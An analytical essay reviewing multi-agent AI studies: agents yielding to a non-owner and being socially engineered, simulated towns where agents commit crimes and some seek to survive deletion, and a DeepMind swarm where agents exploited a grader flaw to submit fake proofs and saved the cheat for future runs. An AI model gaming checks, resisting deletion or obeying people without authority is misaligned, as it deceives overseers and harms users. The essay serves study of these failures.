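Each concession was a little larger than the last, and Ash never checked whether Alex was entitled to it. When Ash agreed to leave and then ignored other users, people who had no part in the dispute lost an assistant. Ash's owner, Wendler, could have settled the matter at any time, but Ash treated Alex's demands as binding until he stepped in after more than an hour. Wendler told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

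Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote. It had no way to mute the channel. The project's website describes the episode as an agent giving in "after 12+ principled refusals", which seems to be a misreading of those announcements. Wendler had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build the site from the paper and the logs.

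Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents lack a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent idea of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe each of them. Without one, an agent tends to satisfy whoever made the most recent, urgent or insistent request. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the model receiving everything as text in one prompt, and they conclude that a better scaffold cannot fully fix this.

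The agents also resisted some attacks. Ash rejected more than fourteen attempts to pass off harmful commands as official ones, and it refused to forge the sender of an email even when Shapira described this as a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails. These requests looked wrong regardless of who made them. The agents seem to have been better at judging what someone was asking for than whether that person had the right to ask, which would explain why they resisted crude attacks but gave in to ordinary-looking requests.

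### A warning and a shared refusal

The researchers list these refusals among their "failed attempts". On the website, Shapira objects to calling them failed experiments, because the agents did the right thing. The objection is fair, but a refusal is weaker evidence than a failure, because a later attempt may succeed. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

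In one case, an agent named Doug warned another, Mira, about a visitor named Shapira. Shapira had separately asked each agent to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. When Andy reminded both agents to handle their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug noticed that Shapira had asked them both to do the same thing. Doug told Mira that this was social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up access or information. Mira admitted that it had "got comfortable" with small requests and promised to refuse such requests from Shapira in future.

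This warning was unprompted and correct, since Shapira was testing how far the agents would go. The researchers found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files. Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* describes such agents' memory this way: "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." So Mira might well have moved the next file. Mira had also asked Andy for guidance, but the published exchange shows it accepting Doug's view without an answer from Andy. A mistaken warning could spread just as easily, as GLM-5.2's warning about the traders did in the AI Village.

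Doug and Mira also refused an attack together. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be Andy, and told them that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and that they should ignore the "fake" Andy on Discord. Both recognised the email as social engineering, and Mira pointed to its urgency and its request that they distrust an established contact. They then asked for confirmation on Discord and received the reply "I am still me, your creator" from Andy's account. Both took this as proof, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy".

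The reply proved nothing, because whoever controlled the account would have written much the same thing. In terms of probability:

odds of a takeover after the reply = odds before × P(reply | takeover) / P(reply | no takeover)

If an impostor and the real Andy are equally likely to send that reply, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A second agent reading the same reply adds no evidence. The agents were right to doubt the email, since fraudulent messages of this kind are common, but their check and their agreement should not have made them more confident. If someone had taken over the account, both agents would have kept obeying it. Shapira and colleagues call the success fragile for this reason.

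The agents also left a real victim no way to prove his identity. The researcher offered photographs and answers to personal questions as proof, and Doug replied that he was "offering authentication methods you control". That was a good reason to reject them, but Doug would also have refused the real Andy if he had been locked out of his accounts. Andy could have avoided the problem by agreeing on a password with the agents in advance and keeping it out of Discord and email.

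## Emergence World: five simulated towns run for fifteen days

In *Agents of Chaos*, visitors provoked most of the failures, and the set-up ruled out a fair comparison between models. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, tried to avoid both problems in a study published in May 2026. It ran five copies of one simulated town, each with ten agents and no human residents. Four towns used one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mix of all four. Roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in every town.

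### Earning a living

Every agent starts with three ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Its energy drains constantly, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. To earn more, agents describe their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, and their neighbours vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal them.

The agents act through more than 120 tools, including ones for sending messages, publishing blog posts and searching the internet. Some tools work only in certain buildings, so an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote and to the police station to file a complaint. Akkil and colleagues gave the agents three kinds of persistent memory: a searchable log of events, a diary, and a record of how the agent gets on with each neighbour.

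Any agent can propose a law, a tax, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of an existing one. An agent that is removed dies. A proposal needs the support of 70% of the town. The proposer counts as a yes, so six more votes are enough in a town of ten. An administrator agent, which the residents cannot see, carries out proposals that pass.

### Crimes supplied as named tools

The toolkit includes tools for punching a neighbour, stealing credits and setting a building on fire. Their descriptions warn that these acts are illegal or criminal, but the arson tool's description also reserves it for when "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads as much like an instruction to act out a role as a prohibition. The main prompt also gives agents a motive for violence, because they have to keep up a score called Influence and the prompt lists punching and intimidating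 others among the ways to raise it. It then adds that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role instructions also recommend "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's tell it to take what it can.

An agent with these instructions may commit arson because the scenario seems to call for an arsonist, so the number of crimes in a town is a poor guide to how agents would behave in an office. Akkil and colleagues reply that they included the tools to create moral dilemmas and see whether agents would use them. A stronger reply is that ten Claude agents had the same tools and instructions for fifteen days and committed no crimes. The tools therefore can't explain the differences between towns, though they may well explain why there was so much crime overall.

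### Two towns survive, two die out

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | none | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |

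Agents in the Grok town were fighting within hours. One called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which punched back within a minute. Over the next hour and a quarter, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. This fighting began too soon to fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

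Crime did not always destroy a town. In the Gemini town, the number of crimes was still rising when the run ended, but nobody had died. Agents die only when they run out of energy or lose a vote, so a town can survive any number of punches if its members keep earning and recharging.

The company published two crime totals for the mixed town. The paper's table adds up to 237, while Akkil and colleagues give 352 in the company's announcement. The difference may be due to intimidation, which the project's web page lists as a crime and the paper's definition leaves out. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The second figure is probably close to the total for the whole town, since the table shows 55 arsons by all ten agents.

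Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, based on the announcement, is that seven of them had died. One of the dead was apparently Mira, a Gemini agent unrelated to the Mira in *Agents of Chaos*. After governance broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company presents this as a milestone. The act is striking, but a vote and a diary entry in a drama about a failing town are weak evidence that the model wanted to stop existing. Mira had also committed 102 of the crimes, so its removal would have slowed the count even if the other agents had learned no restraint.

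Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and published figures for one representative run. They report that the numbers varied but the overall pattern for each town stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the peace in the Claude town was due to chance. It doesn't show how much specific figures, such as the number of survivors in the mixed town, vary between runs.

They also argue that an operator could predict a town's fate from its first week. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns can't test this, because both were extinct by then. In the first seven days of logs from two other towns, a model judge flagged 249 violations in the Gemini town and 127 in the mixed town. Every Gemini agent survived, while seven agents in the mixed town died, so a forecast based on violations would have picked the wrong town to fail. The judge overcounted, but probably not by enough to reverse the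 order. A useful forecast would need other signs, perhaps the agents' credit balances, and would have to be tested on many more than five towns.

Akkil and colleagues say that the towns ended up in a few distinct types of state instead of spreading along a scale, but they assigned the types themselves. Their rubric counts a town as collapsed if fewer than half its agents are still operating before the fifteen days are up. The GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town both meet that definition, but the paper labels the first "dysfunction" and the second "complexity".

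### Fifty-eight proposals and about seven votes against

On the first day, agents in the Claude town passed about a dozen measures, including a tax on inactive neighbours, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. By the end of the run, they had added 32 articles to a constitution that began with five.

They cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat 55–85% approval as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping. The agents' prompt included an instruction to weigh each proposal and not simply vote for everything.

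The voting rule exaggerates the agreement a little. A proposal passes as soon as it has enough support, so up to three of the ten agents may never record a view. Agents can also discuss and revise a proposal before they vote, so a unanimous vote might follow a real argument. But if a third of the agents had regularly disagreed, they would have cast far more than seven votes against before the proposals passed. Ten copies of one model are also likely to find the same arguments convincing, as Claudius and its manager did in Anthropic's shop, so ten yes votes in this town were closer to one opinion than to ten independent ones.

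The count of new articles also doesn't measure whether anyone obeyed them, which Akkil and colleagues say is a separate question from what the agents enacted. A tax on inactivity, for instance, has an effect only if somebody collects it.

### A town that failed by doing too little

The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes in a week, one of the lowest counts in the study, but all of them died. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, attributes the deaths to the agents forgetting to prioritise their own survival. Proposals reached the town hall, but nobody voted on them. Only about a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by three or more agents.

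The paper's figures give a rough idea of how inactive they were. If two crimes made up 0.4% of the town's actions, the ten agents took about 500 actions in total, or 50 each. The same calculation for the mixed town gives around 1,000 actions for two GPT-5-mini agents, ten times as many per agent. This estimate is crude because it relies on a rounded percentage. If it is roughly right, different neighbours affected how much these agents did far more than how often they broke rules.

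This town would have scored almost as well as Claude's on a safety test that counted only forbidden acts. An agent that stops working may cost a business as much as one that misbehaves, and may be harder to notice because it triggers no alarm.

### Normative drift in the mixed town

The study's most important claim is that the mixed town showed normative drift, so a model that behaves well among its own kind may behave differently elsewhere. Akkil and colleagues base this on a comparison of violation rates, meaning the number of violations divided by the number of actions:

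| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The GPT-5-mini result is based on two violations in one town and five in the other, so one violation more or less would change it. The Gemini shift, a fall of about one percentage point in the average rate, is also too small to interpret, because the rates of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town differed by up to a factor of thirteen. Flora had a rate of 7.8%, Mira 3.1% and Anchor 0.6%. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

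The Grok agents changed much more. They committed ten violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, and at their old rate they would have committed about 105. Crimes tend to come in bursts, so the actions were not independent trials, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents behaved better because most of their neighbours did.

The Grok town's early death is not enough to explain the change. Its 4.6% rate covers only about four days, so if Grok agents are most violent at the start, those in the mixed town could have lowered their average by living longer. But at 4.6%, 183 crimes imply about 4,000 actions, or 400 per agent. Even if the three Grok agents in the mixed town had committed all ten of their violations in their first 400 actions each, their rate over that period would have been only 0.8%.

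The Grok town's collapse may also matter because agents that are running out of credits have more reason to steal. Every agent in that town eventually died. The mixed town had the most active economy in the study, with agents voluntarily giving each other 4.4 credits per agent per day, so a Grok agent there may have been able to get by without stealing. Greater wealth could have reduced theft in this way even if no agent's attitude to the rules had changed.

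The roles also differed. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the intelligence specialist and the engineer. In its own town, it also ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both took part in the first fights. In the mixed town, Gemini ran those two roles and the behaviour analyst, whose job is to manipulate other agents. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from their roles. Roles can't explain all of it, because the Gemini conflict mediator was the most peaceful of the three despite its instructions to seek confrontation. It would be fairer to compare Grok's scientist, intelligence specialist and engineer in the mixed town with the same three characters in the Grok town.

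Retaliation could also produce a large drop without any change in disposition. Suppose agents commit *s* unprovoked crimes and every crime provokes *r* further crimes on average. The total is then

*s* + *sr* + *sr*² + … = *s* / (1 − *r*)

With ten unprovoked crimes and *r* = 0.9, the total is 100. If only Grok agents hit back and they choose their victims at random, the total is lower in the mixed town. Only two of a Grok agent's nine neighbours there run on Grok, so *r* falls to 0.2 and the total to 12.5. These invented numbers illustrate how agents that hit back can be many times more violent when they live together than when they are scattered among calmer neighbours. Akkil describes something like this in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). He says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and that crimes spread in the same way.

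Flora and Mira's 143 acts of violence in the mixed town count against retaliation as the full explanation. The Grok agents probably had plenty of provocation, unless the pair mostly attacked other agents.

An agent's neighbours probably do affect its behaviour, but the study does not show that the Grok agents adopted better norms. To test this, researchers could put one Grok agent in a fixed role among nine Claude agents, repeat the run many times, and do the same with nine Grok neighbours and the same supply of credits. If the agent behaved differently among Claude agents, and the difference persisted after it moved back among Grok agents, that would be good evidence that it had adopted a norm and was not merely responding to its surroundings.

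### Why Kade stole from Flora

The company's announcement emphasises the opposite change, from good to bad. It reports that Claude agents that were peaceful in their own town took up intimidation and theft in the mixed one, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. This is based on an increase from no violations to three in 8,168 actions.

One agent, Kade, committed all three violations. Flora had been burning buildings since the fourth day. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned both Kade's home and the public library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. The threat arguably should not count, because the paper defines violations as punches, thefts and arson.

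The numbers are too small to show a change even in Kade's behavior. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would commit an average of 1.3 violations in the 1,826 actions it took in the Claude town, and the chance of it committing none would be about a quarter. Its three mixed-town violations were part of one quarrel, so it is fairer to count them as a single event, which raises the chance to nearer two-thirds.

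Kade also had no reason to retaliate in the Claude town, where nobody burned its house. Its model may have been equally likely to retaliate in both towns, but Kade was provoked in only one. There, it took credits from the arsonist and then stopped. If it had learned a norm of theft, it might have started stealing from neighbours who had done nothing to it, or kept stealing after the quarrel ended.

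The episode is still useful, because a company that had only watched Claude agents for fifteen days in a peaceful town would have had no example of how they respond to an attack. But it is better evidence that the peaceful town was an incomplete test than that agents behave worse around others who misbehave. The largest shift in the study was towards safer behaviour in a mixed town. Akkil and colleagues describe that town's majority inconsistently. They attribute the Grok agents' restraint to a majority that committed few violations, but a few paragraphs later they praise the two Claude agents for resisting a majority that committed many. The first description is more accurate, since two agents committed nine-tenths of the crimes.

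### A research programme and a resident who never arrived

The two Claude agents in the mixed town also produced some of the study's most constructive behaviour. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It fitted a relationship between each agent's aggression and its scientific output, and listed four predictions with probabilities so that someone could score them later. It also cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. Lovely also laid 47 bricks to build a five-column monument to agents that had died.

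Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organised research programme and argue that developers should measure such things as well as crimes. They do not vouch for Lovely's statistics, which covered only five agents. The programme was also less spontaneous than "self-organised" suggests. The prompt describes scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town. Kade's role includes publishing every result, and Lovely's includes preserving shared history and creating rituals. Agents also gain Influence by publishing blog posts. But the continuity between papers did not come from the instructions. Lovely found earlier papers and built on them, whereas agents in the AI Village mostly wrote documents that nobody read.

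The mixed town also planned to replace some of its dead. Its agents proposed a new resident called Lux, a "metabolic auditor", and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Over the next several days, the survivors passed a welcome protocol, drew up rules for restoring the town's history, and published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would raise their number from three to four and make the group more tolerant of faults. This is correct under the standard theory of distributed computing, in which *n* members can reach reliable agreement despite *f* members that lie or fail only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one that lies or fails.

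Lux never appeared, and no town in the study ever gained a resident. The paper lists Lux twice, once among the town's attempts at renewal and once as an example of misinformation about an agent that did not exist. Both descriptions fit, although "misinformation" may be unfair to the agents. An administrator run by the platform kept the town's official record, which listed the proposal as carried out. If the error began there, the agents had better grounds for believing in Lux than the AI Village agents had for believing in their list of 93 contacts. Both groups organised days of work around something that nobody had checked.

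### Larger models in September

Akkil and colleagues chose small, cheap models because running ten agents for fifteen days takes a lot of computing. They warn that each company's best model might behave differently and that the results are not a ranking. The comparison was also uneven because the version of Grok they used answers without reasoning first.

In September 2026, the company reported a second, sixteen-day experiment. It had planned to use larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning version of Grok. Baronchelli (2026) counts eight populations in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, while 杨 counts seven in the Chinese report *AI模拟实验现失控行为*. The counts would agree if the eighth was a mixed town like the one in the first experiment. This time the researchers also staged emergencies such as phishing attacks and false rumours.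 In one case, according to 杨, agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to kill a neighbour. Some agents looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed that humans might end the experiment.

The Grok town again failed to last half the run, according to TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026). If the company used the model it had planned to, this second failure weakens the objection that the first town collapsed because it ran on a cheap model that did not reason. The cause could still lie in the town itself, such as an economy that suits some models' habits better than others'.

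Most of the press coverage was about language. Agents invented expressions that spread through their towns unprompted. Baronchelli, who has studied shared vocabularies for twenty years, cites "cold hands", which came to mean independent reviewers. TIC's en la Web reports that human observers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town, compared with under 5% for Qwen and Mistral. Agents used the best-known phrase, "the ledger remembers", to warn each other that their actions were on record and would affect their reputations. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that agents used it more than five thousand times, and describes an agent on a Mistral model giving colleagues this warning. Observers understood nearly everything in the Mistral town, so a local catchphrase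 doesn't necessarily make a conversation hard to follow.

These results matter for oversight because a log is useful only if someone can read it. They provide little evidence about normative drift. Testing for that would require measuring violation rates again in the single-model towns and a mixed one. The same company ran both experiments, and no outside group appears to have repeated either. Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing logs of the first experiment, including the records behind the violation tables, which would let outsiders check the counts.

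### The case for testing populations

If a model's behaviour depends on the agents around it, testing it alone can miss important failures. Akkil and colleagues therefore propose testing models in place, in representative mixtures and under realistic working conditions. Their colleague Prasenjit Dey adds in Shaastra that a business may run agents from several suppliers, some of whom test less carefully than others.

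The Grok result gives this argument some support. In their own towns, Grok and Gemini agents broke rules at nearly the same rate, so a regulator would have rated the two models alike. In the mixed town, the Gemini rate was about ten times higher. But a regulator could still have identified the main danger from the single-model towns, since the model with the highest rate there committed nearly all the crimes in the mixed town. The study also never tested an agent alone. Even the Claude town had ten agents, so the experiment compares single-model groups with mixed ones and does not measure what isolated testing would miss.

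Testing every mixture would also require many long runs. Four models can fill ten roles in 4¹⁰ ways, just over a million, and each town takes fifteen days. Even if it did not matter which model filled which role, there would be 286 combinations. Developers could run a smaller test by surrounding one agent with scripted neighbours that steal, lie or burn its house down on a schedule, and recording what it takes to make the agent retaliate. This would have tested Kade directly. It would miss surprises like the preparations for Lux, which no one would have thought to script, so developers would still need some long runs with real mixtures.

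Akkil and colleagues also argue that training and filtering can never fully guarantee safety, so software outside the model should make dangerous actions impossible. They cite mathematical results that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour a model is capable of, and that no filter can reliably catch every harmful request. A prompt that forbids arson works only if the agent complies, whereas a software check that rejected every arson request would have prevented all 55 fires in the mixed town. The mathematical results show that a determined attacker can get past training and filters, not that ordinary neighbours will, but such a check would be useful either way.

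Real tools are harder to control than a tool for arson because they also have legitimate uses. Many employers will give agents a tool for making payments, and a theft can look exactly like an authorised transfer. To tell them apart, the check would need information about who approved the payment and what it was for. It also wouldn't stop lies told in conversation, and the crime-free Claude town had the most verified cases of those.

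Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Verdict reports that the company presented the study as evidence of a need for guardrails based on formal verification, mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules. Its press list, *Emergence coverage*, includes 47 items about the first experiment and an October announcement of its record results in formal reasoning and verified code. Akkil and colleagues say they are not making causal claims about the models, and they published the prompts, so readers can judge how strongly the scenario invites crime. Their argument for external checks doesn't depend on the towns, because a bank that lets an agent move money should limit what it can transfer even if every simulated agent behaved perfectly.

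## DeepMind's hundred mathematics agents: cheating and protest

Emergence AI recommends software checks outside the model, but such a check protects a system only until an agent finds a hole in it. In September 2026, six researchers at Google DeepMind described such a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026). To study collaboration, they had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, work together on mathematics. One agent found a hole, and others learned of it through a shared library.

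### Thirty-seven proofs and thirty-four fakes

The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions, such as whether the square of a prime ever divides a Fermat number. According to tbreak, a technology site, the prompt described the agents as peers at a scientific conference and gave each a random mathematical speciality.

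The agents could post on a public message board, send private messages and read the library. When an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library, and the problem belonged permanently to the agent that had submitted first. The prompt told agents that their proofs "must be mathematically genuine". It also warned that the organisers would detect any attempts to get round the grader and give no credit for them.

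The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run started at 11:18 and that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck on a problem and found a flaw in the grader that let it claim credit for conjectures it had not proved. It saved the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents got credit for the other 34 problems with fake proofs.

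The group had been solving a problem about every 92 seconds, but now finished one every 48 seconds. Honest agents should have slowed down, because the hardest conjectures were among those left. The score alone would have given an organiser good reason to be suspicious.

### How many agents cheated

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Nine "exploiters" ignored the ban, and five "converts" held back at first and then cheated. Twenty-four "whistleblowers" refused to cheat and objected to it. The other 62 never noticed.

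Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 14 (37%) used it and the other 24 obeyed the ban. The Next Web's headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the cheat was, because it includes agents that didn't know about it. The site's conclusion that the ban "failed entirely" is also too strong.

These percentages describe one run of less than an hour and a half. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a one-off, but neither says how large the groups were in those runs. The agents also read one another's work, so they can't be treated as a hundred independent observations. The percentages could have been quite different with the same model if prover-theta had found the flaw ten minutes before the end, or if another agent had warned everyone at once.

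All 100 agents had the same underlying model and nearly the same prompt. In Emergence World, ten copies of Claude voted together almost every time, but these copies of Gemini ended up on opposite sides. Their assigned specialities, chance, and what each agent read first may have contributed.

### How a fake proof became an example

The library was meant to spread good technique. Agents that went there to learn from successful proofs found the fake proofs, worked out how the fakes had passed and saved the method in their own notes. Agents then spread it further through private messages. The system added fakes to the library automatically, so prover-theta didn't have to persuade anyone.

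Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that some agents saw fakes passing the grader and concluded that they would not be penalised for breaking the ban. Prover-mu had feared getting zero credit, but after looking in the library it wrote that the prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

The prompt contained a rule that proofs must be genuine and a prediction that the organisers would detect cheating. The library showed that the prediction was false, but this did not change the rule. An agent that had obeyed only because it expected cheating to be caught no longer had a reason to obey.

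Other agents that turned to cheating cited the race for credit. Prover-nu tried to win "with math alone" but began cheating after cheaters had repeatedly taken the problems it was working on. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the pool of problems shrank.

### What an honest proof was worth

An invented example shows why the race mattered. Suppose an honest agent needs 20 minutes to attempt a problem and has a 50% chance of proving it. If no other agent takes the problem first, the attempt is worth 0.5 credits on average. Now suppose that cheaters clear the whole pool at a steady rate over 27 minutes, in random order. The probability that the agent's problem is still open after *t* minutes is

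1 − *t*/27

After 20 minutes this is 7/27, or about 0.26, so the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 credits. An agent that needs half an hour earns nothing, however good its proof is.

Let *q* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the grader will catch a fake. A fake takes almost no time, so it earns about 1 − *q* credits on average. This is more than honest work earns if *q* is below 0.5 when no other agents cheat, or below 0.87 when they do. The threshold rises because other agents' cheating reduces what honest work earns. Each fake in the library also gives the agent a reason to lower *q*.

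The penalty was also weak, even if the threat was real. An agent that lost credit for a fake would have lost about a minute and could have gone back to honest work. But the whistleblowers faced the same incentives and refused to cheat, so the incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

### Experiments on copying

We can't tell from a single case how much of the cheating spread because agents were competing over a shrinking pool and how much because they saw others cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of seeing others cheat without a shrinking pool. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and were told not to write code just to pass that test. When agents on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's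 accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating can therefore spread even without a race. An accepted cheat seems to show other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat that stays in a library still shows agents how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

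The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in the tests for *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). That paper also found that agents on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat.

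Vaid's results are also relevant to the note that prover-theta saved for future runs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. These were ordinary notes about the work, though, and a note that deliberately records a working cheat could have a larger effect.

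Agents can also follow honest examples. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams with a scripted teammate that had met a similar faulty test. Among agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when the teammate was silent, 98% when it said it had cheated, and 45% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. The DeepMind library stored only submissions that the grader accepted, so it held no examples of the honest response, such as an agent admitting defeat after trying a conjecture for half an hour.

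### Audits, a boycott and an unread complaint box

The first agent to protest was Prover-beta, which was checking its colleagues' work in the library when it discovered that many of the proofs were fake. It told three peers, "we have been swindled!" It also filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until they had restored integrity.

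Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a local test file but did not submit a fake. It reported the bug, posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board, and left the simulation. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the grader, including prover-zeta and prover-iota, which had themselves cheated.

None of this slowed the cheating. The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances to the organisers, but skybrian, in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes the paper's statement that the channel "operated unmonitored during the run". The researchers read the complaints afterwards. If the boycott had any effect, it probably helped the cheaters by removing an honest competitor.

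The public warnings did not reach most of the group either. The 62 unaware agents were still reasoning about difficult conjectures while the others emptied the pool. When they came back for more work, some asked for new problems in an endless loop, and others left because they assumed the group had finished. GPT-5.6 Sol missed its teammate's message in Ozer and colleagues' experiment for a similar reason. It submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the chat.

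Vaid offers another explanation for why the warnings failed. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. By the time DeepMind's whistleblowing agents objected, the grader had already accepted the fakes.

It isn't clear how far the protesters were defending a norm. The cheaters were taking problems that honest agents wanted, so an agent that cared only about its own credit would also have had reason to complain. Prover-phi suspected that the researchers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment", and an agent that suspects this might protest because it thinks that is how to pass. The Next Web calls Prover-phi's guess correct, although it also says that nobody had set out to test for cheating.

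Other models may not protest at all. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, where a teammate's cheating did not harm the other agents, the two Claude models reported it to the user 87–97% of the time and the other five models at most 20% of the time. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat hardly changed the overall rate (31% with the auditor, 29% without). Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study, led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, in which models protected their peers instead. Some critics think the result came from how the researchers structured the experiment.

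### Norms without the means to enforce them

Paglieri and colleagues call the episode "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". There is good evidence that the institutions failed, since no agent could dispute a claim, remove a fake from the library or penalise a cheater, and no person was reading the complaints. But it is too generous to rule out a failure of normative capacity, because 14 agents knew about the ban and broke it, and a group that includes agents with good norms can still need protection from agents like these.

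The researchers also did not run the group again with enforcement tools, so they cannot say whether whistleblowers would have used them well. Agents in the AI Village have warned one another about a supposed pressure campaign, probably because they misread the situation, and cheaters could also use a power to delete entries. A vote might not have settled the matter, because the whistleblowers made up only 63% of the agents that knew about the cheating, and Emergence World required 70% to pass a proposal. The whistleblowers' claims were easier to check than those in most workplace disputes, since anyone could test a suspected fake, as prover-rho did.

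The proposed remedies draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as such a resource. They recommend giving agents a say in the rules, providing ways to resolve conflicts, and using graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher with each offence. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a formula for graduated sanctions, in which an offender with *k* past offences receives an extra penalty of λ*k*, where λ sets how steeply the penalty rises.

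Applied to the invented example, with *k* as the number of times the grader has already caught an agent, a fake is worth

(1 − *q*) − *q*λ*k*

With *q* and λ both at 0.5, this comes to 0.5 credits for an agent with a clean record, 0.25 after one catch and 0 after two. Honest work is worth 0.13 credits, so an agent that cares only about credit stops cheating after the second catch, having got away with two fakes on average. Fourteen such agents would take 28 of the 34 problems before the penalties stopped them. Even with an enormous λ they would take about 14 problems, because the first offence carries no extra penalty. Mild early sanctions suit a community that lasts for years, but they may be too slow for one that uses up its resource in 27 minutes.

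Limits that do not depend on an agent's fear of punishment would work faster. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, combines warnings, rate limits, suspensions and bans. It distinguishes deterring an agent from containing the damage it does. If the grader had accepted at most one proof per agent every half hour, 14 cheaters could have taken no more than 14 problems in those 27 minutes. Honest agents would probably have lost little, since 100 of them had solved only 37 problems in almost an hour. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would also require a decision about who may add to shared memory and on what evidence. Vaid similarly recommends that a system label work "accepted" only after it has passed hidden tests.

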